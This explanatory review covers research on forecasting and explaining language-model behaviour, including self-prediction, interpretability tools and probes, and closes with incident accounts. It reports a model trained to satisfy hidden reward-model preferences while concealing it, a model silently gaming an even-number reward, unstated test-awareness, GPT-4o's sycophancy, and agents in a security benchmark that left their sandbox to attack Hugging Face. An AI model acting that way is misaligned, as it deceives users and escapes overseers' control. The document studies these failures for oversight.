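Models made consistently more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. For harmful behaviour, the rates they predicted for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower. If a model predicted that agents would lie in 30 per cent of cases, we would expect it to predict about 15 per cent for itself. The gap was 9 points when the model saw the exact questions. For capability, models predicted higher scores for themselves.

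A model's assurance that it would never lie is poor evidence that it won't. Asking what a capable AI agent would do, instead of what "you" would do, predicted behaviour at least as well and removed much of the flattery. If this result holds, evaluators should ask the general question. The researchers added the comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the findings they had specified in advance.

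More capable models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the correlation for self-reports was 0.02 higher for leading models than for smaller ones, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate advantage. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved some of their predictions, but the improvements didn't extend to other evaluations or types of question. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Guo and colleagues had the same problem and reduced it by penalising changes in behaviour during training.

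### Explaining one answer and forecasting many

Mayne et al. and Binder et al. seem to have found self-knowledge in models, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost none. Much of the difference comes from what the models had to do. In Mayne et al., the model had one patient's details and its own answer to work from, and the reader had to predict its answer about a very similar patient. If the model mentioned age and blood pressure, the reader had most of what they needed to make that prediction.

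To predict how often it would give in on chemistry questions, a model would have to simulate many conversations, work out its response in each and count the results. It may be able to simulate one short answer, as Binder and colleagues suggest, but the total need not be stored anywhere in the network. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar suggestion. A model computes its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training might teach it to report something about the answer. Its rate across hundreds of prompts results from its weights, but the model may never calculate that rate.

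People sometimes have the same difficulty. A teacher may be able to say why she gave an essay a B, but not what share of the essays she marks get one. She can check her mark book, though, whereas a model normally starts each conversation without a record of the others.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. Explanations by other models provided about nine-tenths of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured, which fits the finding that models' statements about themselves are mostly general knowledge. The strongest evidence that these statements contain more than general knowledge comes from Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task and asked about tiny details of single answers. Predicting such details would be little help to a company deciding whether to let a model handle refunds.

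### Training a forecaster

Outsiders with a good record of a model's behaviour often predict it better than the model does, so we could train an outsider to do the forecasting. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) built forecasters that read a reasoning trace, meaning the prompt, chain of thought and answer from a single run. A forecaster then predicts either how likely the model is to repeat the answer if it runs again or how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt.

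To make the training examples, the researchers ran the model ten times on each prompt, and ten more times with each part of the prompt removed in turn. Suppose a model outputs "true" in all ten runs when given a claim with its supporting evidence, but in only two of ten runs with the second sentence removed. That sentence gets a score of 0.8. Each forecaster began as a copy of the model it would predict, and the researchers trained it to produce these scores from one trace.

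For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same traces without the forecasters' training. The scores are rank correlations, which measure how well a forecaster puts cases in order. For a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster scored 0.65 at predicting which parts of the prompt mattered, compared with 0.52 for Claude and 0.42 for GPT-5.4. At predicting whether the model would repeat its answer, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.27 for Claude and 0.22 for GPT-5.4.

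The researchers conclude that a trace contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this for forecasts of repeated answers. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the study's main model, the score on these forecasts fell from 0.57 to 0.32 when the forecaster couldn't see the chain of thought. But the score for predicting which parts of the prompt mattered fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the forecaster seems to have learned almost everything it needed from the prompt and the answer.

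OLMo had no advantage in reading its own reasoning traces. When it read them without special training, it did substantially worse than Claude and GPT-5.4. A forecaster that began as a copy of OLMo beat one that began with random weights. This doesn't show that the forecaster needed OLMo's weights in particular, because a different trained model might also have been a good starting point.

The forecasters did much worse on unfamiliar material. The researchers trained them on two of three question sets and tested them on the third, before and after brief extra training on it.

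| Rank correlation on the third set | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the prompt that mattered: factual claims | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Parts of the prompt that mattered: logic puzzles | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Parts of the prompt that mattered: mathematics | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Repeating the answer: factual claims | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Repeating the answer: logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.44 |
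| Repeating the answer: mathematics | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Before the extra training, the forecasters could barely predict whether the model would repeat its answer to a logic puzzle. That training requires running the model many times on the new kind of question, which is the work the forecaster was supposed to save. It could still be worthwhile for a company that handles a million similar requests, because a trained forecaster uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that Claude or GPT-5.4 needs to read a trace. Levy and colleagues accept that they haven't shown how well the method works on tasks very different from those in training.

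### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

Smolin and Wilder used a simpler method that worked better on unfamiliar questions. They predicted a model's answers about a case from *z*, the degree of belief they had inferred from its other answers. Their cases were the kidney patients, hidden-role games in which the model had to work out whether a player was the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results it had to predict.

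The predictions were scored by how often they put two cases in the right order. For example, if the model decides to test one patient and not another, the prediction should give the first patient the higher chance of a test. Guessing would be right half the time, while the predictions for the most capable models were right 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

The method can also predict decisions under instructions it has never seen. We might tell a model to order a test if the chance of disease is above one third, or tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test. A third version offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. For someone who simply wants the best average result, all three imply the same threshold, τ = 1/3. Smolin and Wilder predicted the probability *P* of a yes with

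$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

where α and β are the same for every version. With invented values of 0 for α and 4 for β, a model that gives the patient a 50 per cent chance of disease would say yes 94 per cent of the time. At a 25 per cent chance, it would do so about 16 per cent of the time.

The researchers fitted α and β on two versions and two subjects, then predicted decisions for the third version in the third subject. For the best models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently.

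With the best models, an observer could get most of this benefit by asking only how likely the patient was to be ill. The model's answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. This doesn't contradict Blandfort and Pawar, because they asked models about their own habits, whereas here the observer asks about a patient and uses the answer to predict what the model will do.

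A model's belief can change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the replies depended on which reasoning came before them. An observer predicting a model's decision should therefore ask for the probability in the same conversation, after the model has reasoned, because a separate copy may have reached a different probability. These were all single decisions about a yes-or-no question, whereas an agent working for an hour makes hundreds, many of which don't depend on any one probability.

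## Explaining and forecasting behaviour from inside the network

The forecasts described so far relied on a model's words or on records of its past answers. Someone who has the weights can also record the activations, the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the answer. These are little help until someone works out what they represent and which of them affected the answer, and researchers have built several tools for this.

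### Splitting activations into features

A neuron in a network is a unit that combines many numbers into one. A typical neuron in a language model is active in several unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to interpret the network one neuron at a time. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that each stand for one concept.

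A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds such patterns. It holds a dictionary of *n* patterns, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, usually far more than the number of activations it has to describe. Given a list of activations *h*, it gives each pattern a strength *f*ᵢ of zero or more, and tries to rebuild the list by adding the patterns together:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule for choosing the strengths, to minimise

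$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the use of features. It pushes most feature strengths to zero, so only a few features describe each list.

For example, a list of two activations, (3, 4), can be rebuilt from a dictionary with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two patterns rebuild the list exactly at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third pattern. If the network used (0.6, 0.8) to represent Texas, the autoencoder would have found it.

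The objective doesn't require the patterns to make sense to people, though many do. A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and looking for what they have in common.

### Tracing a single answer

Hundreds of features can be active at one token, and many of them have nothing to do with the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to an output and by what route. Their method uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it receives. A transcoder takes the numbers going into the second block of a layer, the one that works on each position separately, and predicts what comes out. Researchers can then put it in the block's place:

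1. They run the model on a prompt and record its activations, including where the attention operation moved information from.
2. They replace the second block of each layer with the transcoder's features. They keep the attention as recorded, and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce as an unexplained correction.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output.
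4. They remove features and links that made little difference, then group and label the rest.
5. They change the important features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In step 3, the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a strength of 1.5, it contributes 3. A feature's incoming contributions add up to its own activation, as long as the total passes a threshold.

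Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a dictionary of 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to promote "Austin". The model was therefore inferring the answer in two steps, not relying only on having memorised it from a similar sentence. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a short cut at the same time.

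The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

*ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found a very similar two-step process in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. People had to interpret those graphs by hand, and *ADAG* is an attempt to have software group and describe the features instead.

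### How the model added 36 and 59

The best-known result of this method is a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, which showed routes running in parallel. One route estimated the total, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a total of about 92. Another route used only the last digits, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer.

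The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people write, whereas its method of adding developed in the weights because it gave right answers.

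The explanation has the same weakness as the students' explanations in the detergent experiment. It describes a plausible way to produce the answer, and anyone who went to school could have given it without observing the model.

The interventions are better evidence than the missing carrying step, because they show that the parallel routes affected the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98. The route for size still put the total in the nineties, and the last digit was 8, as expected from adding 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

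An explanation of how the model adds 36 and 59 can also be tested on a different task. The feature that combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 was also active in some lists of academic references. In one list, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting point of 1959, which gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that combines two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who knew only how the model did 36 + 59 could have predicted that the last digit would change to 8.

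### When the inside agrees with the answer

Models' explanations are sometimes accurate, unlike the one in the addition example. Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical case in which its explanation matched the graph. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure. When asked for one more symptom to check, the model suggested disturbed vision and explained that her condition looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

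The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating these, followed by those for blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about a poor appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease, which it had also represented as a possible diagnosis. So the diagnosis it named had affected its answer. The diagnosis was obvious in this case, and we can't assume the model would be as easy to follow on a patient who puzzled doctors.

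A graph can also show something about an answer before the model writes it. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Similar interventions at other tokens had no effect on the rhyme.

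This could help forecast how some poems will end, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the planned word. If we found no planned word, we couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they think the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples because the method had worked, so we can't use those examples to estimate how often a model's account of itself is wrong.

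Some of the gaps come from the features. In Haiku, they failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the blocks' output (a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent). Ameisen and colleagues also built a complete substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model, without the corrections from step 2. Its most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

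The corrections make the substitute's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, but the substitute may still reach it in a different way. To check, the researchers made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. In a separate, more encouraging comparison, when the graph gave one feature a large influence over another, suppressing the first in the original model tended to have a large effect on the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

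The graphs also take attention as given. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph would show that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It would not show why the model attended to that word rather than another, which is what we wanted to know. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made the graphs for many prompts essentially useless.

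Researchers lose more of the explained behaviour when they simplify the graph enough to read it. The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of links. The usual trimming removes about nine-tenths of the features and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent. It can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

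Interventions may put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. This might have happened in the experiment described earlier, where the model gave a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, because the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation. The result still shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their normal activation.

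### Turning activations into sentences

Reading a graph takes patience and skill, so researchers have also tried to get descriptions in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. Their system has two parts, both made from copies of the model they want to study:

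- The verbalizer receives a list of activations from one layer, inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to work out the original activations.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back. The two parts train together to minimise

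$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where *z* is the text that the verbalizer writes about the activations *h*, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover them. The verbalizer earns a reward for text that leads to a good reconstruction.

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average activation would score 0 on the researchers' scale, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

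Without safeguards, training could lead the two parts to develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, and added a penalty for drifting from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the sentences.

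Researchers can also test the text by editing it. For the couplet about the carrot, the verbalizer's description of the line break in Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in a house of a cat.

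A second edit is harder to dismiss, because it didn't contain the new answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activations.

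### Descriptions that are partly false

The verbalizer often makes false claims, and training didn't make them rarer. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it might name a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

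We can check claims about a passage by reading it, but the claims we most want are about what the model is doing with the passage, and we have no text to compare those with. The researchers faced this problem when they asked whether Opus 4.6 represented some situations as tests without saying so. On 16 safety and ability tests, they took descriptions of 50 tokens from each reply and counted the reply if any description mentioned being tested. More than 5 per cent of replies met this criterion on ten of the tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

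Nobody can look up what the model "believed", so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. The rate of flagged conversations tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more like ordinary requests. It rose when they added a pattern of activations associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests.

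Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this isn't enough. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a description if the reconstructor can recover the activations from it.
2. To recover them, the reconstructor needs to know which activations they were. It doesn't need to know what they do in the model.
3. A description can therefore score well while giving a false account of what the activations do.

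A false sentence can still be a useful label, just as a number plate identifies a broken-down car without explaining the fault. If the verbalizer always named the same king when a passage was about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to associate that king with Korean history. The verbalizer would then be rewarded for a false sentence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements fit this worry quite well. When they deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction most. But removing a false claim related to the passage did more harm than removing an unrelated one, so some of the false claims carried information.

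The interventions show that the described activations affect the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld accept this but deny that it confirms the description. In the experiment with odd numbers, the added pattern may simply have acted like a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers are bad. In the experiments on tests, the activations might instead represent artificial-looking prompts or the usual format of exam questions, and would still have changed in the same way. They contrast these experiments with the Dallas example, where researchers first said what the Texas features represented and then ran a test that could have proved them wrong. They grant that even this test relied on features from a substitute model.

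The objection matters less for some purposes, such as finding out which tests a model responds to differently from real use. A tester doing this has little need to know whether the model represents "this is a test" or "this looks like an exam". The distinction matters a great deal if someone quotes the description as the model's reason. Šekrst and Geld worry about this because Anthropic publicly introduced the method as turning Claude's "thoughts into text", and a regulator might treat the output as testimony.

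*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a doubt about the training as well. Its experiments started with a verbalizer that had learned to write plausible descriptions, but training reduced the share that were plausible from 21 to 7.6 per cent. A version that started with implausible descriptions barely improved, from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. An implausible description, such as one about dogs for a baking recipe, could still be true, since the network might be doing something strange. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative with training, and the results may differ because of the size of the models or the way they started. But if plausibility depends so heavily on the starting point, much of it comes from the summaries that the verbalizer imitated at first.

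All these methods also depend on the model holding information in a form that words can express. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that models have a shared workspace of such representations. If they are right, a description could be accurate about the workspace and still miss everything that happens outside it. The two routes for addition might be an example of what it would miss, since the model used them but could not describe them.

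### Simple probes and elaborate features

Many practical questions don't require an explanation. A company may just want to know whether a user's request is harmful, and it can train a probe to tell it. A probe is a simple formula that takes in activations and estimates the chance that something is true:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Researchers set the weights and the constant *b* using examples with known answers, such as requests people have marked as harmful or harmless.

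In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of two probes for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary probe detected them almost perfectly, even when they were unlike its training examples. A probe limited to about 20 of a sparse autoencoder's features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected features that stand for real concepts to carry over better to new cases. It decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

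This result undermines the idea that finding features is a first step towards better predictions, at least on this task. The features may still be useful for explanation. A detector needs all the information that helps it separate two kinds of request, and an autoencoder discards some of it to keep the description short.

Autoencoders also did poorly in a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a model and find the cause of its behaviour. Researchers had first trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on invented documents about 52 odd preferences in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to satisfy 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

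Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any of the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents without one. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the chocolate with getting a high score from a reward model. When the agents could search the invented documents, they often found the answer almost immediately and the natural language autoencoder added nothing, so an investigator with access to the right records may not need to look inside the network.

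Lindsey and colleagues had earlier examined the same kind of model using features from a different dictionary. A feature for the reward-model preferences was active in all 100 short conversations, but only once when they presented the same messages without the conversation format. Suppressing several such features greatly reduced some of the model's odd habits. For example, the share of its answers about law schools that ended with advice to call the emergency services fell from 42 to 6 per cent.

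The same features only partly explained why the model recommended chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "chocolate", and suppressing the features changed the answer to "vegetables". However, the graph showed that most of the support for "chocolate" came from other features, related to recipes in general. Training had apparently built in a habit of recommending chocolate that was separate from pleasing the reward model. When the alternatives are almost as likely, removing a small contribution can be enough to change an answer, so an intervention can change the answer without targeting its main cause.

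### Forecasting an answer before it begins

Researchers have also trained probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct, or whether the model is likely to invent facts. These probes use the activations that the model produces while it reads the question. Each one predicts a single outcome, which the researchers chose in advance.

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, tried a more general method. They used a model's activations while it read a prompt to predict its average activations over the whole answer, before it had written the first token. The same forecast can then be used with many different probes. They mainly studied Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. They collected four separate answers to each of 500,000 real user prompts and trained several forecasting programs on the results.

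The simplest program computed a weighted sum of the activations at the prompt's last token. It beat the more complicated neural networks when there were few training prompts, but it soon stopped improving with more prompts, and the networks overtook it. The researchers had trained all of the programs on ordinary requests, but the forecasts also worked on WeirdChat, a catalogue of prompts that produce unexpected behaviour, and on a standard test of following instructions.

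Some of the programs predicted a range of possible answers instead of one average. The table shows how well one of them forecast the variation in answers to a prompt.

| Prompts | Rank correlation between forecast and actual variation | Forecast variation divided by actual variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Unexpected behaviour | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| Following instructions | 0.68 | 1.5 |

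The program predicted quite well which prompts would produce the most varied answers, but it overestimated the variation in every set. It was least accurate on both measures for the prompts where a warning would be most useful.

He and Jiralerspong then tested whether the forecasts could predict behaviour. They trained probes to recognise four groups of behaviour, including deception and self-harm, from the activations of finished answers. They applied these probes to the forecast activations and compared the results with a simple baseline probe that predicted the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. Using the forecasts gave better predictions in all four groups, though some gains were small. A language model had labelled the answers, with little human checking, so part of what the probes learned may be how that model tends to label answers.

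The forecast is made before the random draws that produce an answer, so even a perfect forecast gives only the rate of a behaviour, not the content of a particular answer. A supervisor could use it to decide which prompts need closer attention, but would still have to read the answers.

Rare behaviour is a problem even for estimating the rate. With four answers to each prompt, a reply that occurs 1 per cent of the time will show up at least once for only about 4 per cent of the prompts where it is possible:

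$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.04$$

The forecasting program would have very few training examples of a behaviour that takes hundreds of runs to observe. He and Jiralerspong used at most 16 answers per prompt, and haven't shown how well their method works for such rare events.

The researchers repeated the forecasts using activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, as it read the same prompts. A program trained on these activations predicted Qwen3.5's answers nearly as well as one that used Qwen3.5's own. The approach also worked for predicting the answers of Google's Gemma 4, which belongs to a different family and splits text into tokens differently.

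This makes it possible to forecast several models with less work. It also suggests that much of the information in the activations concerns the prompt's topic and the kind of answer it calls for, which any competent model would represent. We saw the same pattern with explanations, where those from other models helped about nine-tenths as much as a model's own. Looking inside a network therefore may not tell us anything specific to that network.

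### Whether there is one right explanation

Different explanations of a network can pass the same tests. For example, a tiny network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", then combine the results. Both procedures give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so we can't tell from the network's behaviour which one it uses.

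Looking inside a network should help show what procedure it follows, but may not settle the matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation that met the field's usual standards. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Even when they checked what happened inside the network, more than one procedure could match it.

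The choice of tool can have a similar effect in language models. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" and traced its answer with two kinds of transcoder. One kind, trained separately on each layer, showed a seven-step chain made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The other, which allows a feature to act on many layers at once, reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter trace is easier to read, but the longer one may be closer to how the network passes the information along.

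Even the same tool can find different features in the same network. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. In one large dictionary, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. The features that differed may still have been useful descriptions, but we can't treat them as a list of the concepts the network contains.

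Disabling part of a system to see what stops working can give a misleading picture of what that part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s computer chip whose design is fully known, treating three video games as its behaviour. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped only one of the games, such as *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors did simple jobs such as adding binary digits and had no special connection with the game, but a neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might conclude that the region was dedicated to it. The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none recovered how the chip processes information. Researchers who study language models have better tools, since they can swap one concept for another and predict the new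 answer. However, nobody has the design of a language model to check their conclusions against.

In reply to the problem of uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that we don't need a single right explanation. If an explanation lets us predict a model's behaviour and change it when necessary, it may not matter that another works equally well. Engineers often use several models of the same bridge. On this view, both graphs for Copenhagen are acceptable as long as they correctly predict the effects of the interventions we care about. Those who want more could demand stricter tests, such as predictions about many other prompts, which would rule out some of the rival explanations.

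This reply seems right for a developer who wants to stop a model from recommending chocolate, but it is less satisfying for a loan applicant who asks what procedure a lender's model applied to her. Changing her postcode might show that it affected the result. The model could have used the postcode as a sign of income, though, or as a sign of ethnicity. If both explanations pass every test the lender has run, she still doesn't know which one to challenge.

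## Investigations of unexpected behaviour in real systems

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which behaviour to study and set up the conditions for it. When a model in real use does something its developer didn't want, investigators have to work backwards from the result using whatever records exist. Two incidents at OpenAI have unusually detailed public accounts. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in July 2026 AI agents it was testing attacked another company.

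### The update that flattered people

OpenAI wanted the update to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across different tasks. The update combined several changes meant to improve how the model used user feedback, its memory of users and fresher data. The company expected the difference to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

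OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that this behaviour clearly went against the company's stated approach. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

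Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions and given it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. Some experienced staff who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

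The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, making the answers look better without improving them. If people approve of flattery, a more flattering model and a more helpful one will both do well in a trial that measures approval.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin". He much preferred *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), which followed three days later, and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

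In the longer account, OpenAI suggested that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the scores that steer the model during post-training. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count with a weight of *w*, the honest answer leads by

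$$(0.8 + 0.4w) - (0.6 + 0.9w) = 0.2 - 0.5w$$

so training favours honesty as long as *w* is below 0.4. If two changes each add 0.25 to *w*, either one alone is harmless, but together they raise it to 0.5 and flattery wins. A developer who tested the changes separately would find nothing wrong.

The example shows only that OpenAI's explanation is possible. The company called it an "early assessment", said that each change "may have played a part", and reported no experiment that isolated any of them. It could have trained versions of the model with different changes left out, but testing every combination would have needed many training runs, because three changes can be combined in eight ways and this update contained more than three.

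Fortune also reported a rival explanation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the withdrawal. He identified differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, so some of the differences may have come from that fix. Even if the edit worked, that wouldn't show that the old prompt caused the flattery, because an instruction can suppress behaviour that came from training. OpenAI could have tested the old and new models with each prompt, but outsiders couldn't because the company had withdrawn the update.

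### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each AI agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI expected the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities.

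About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Most or all of the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

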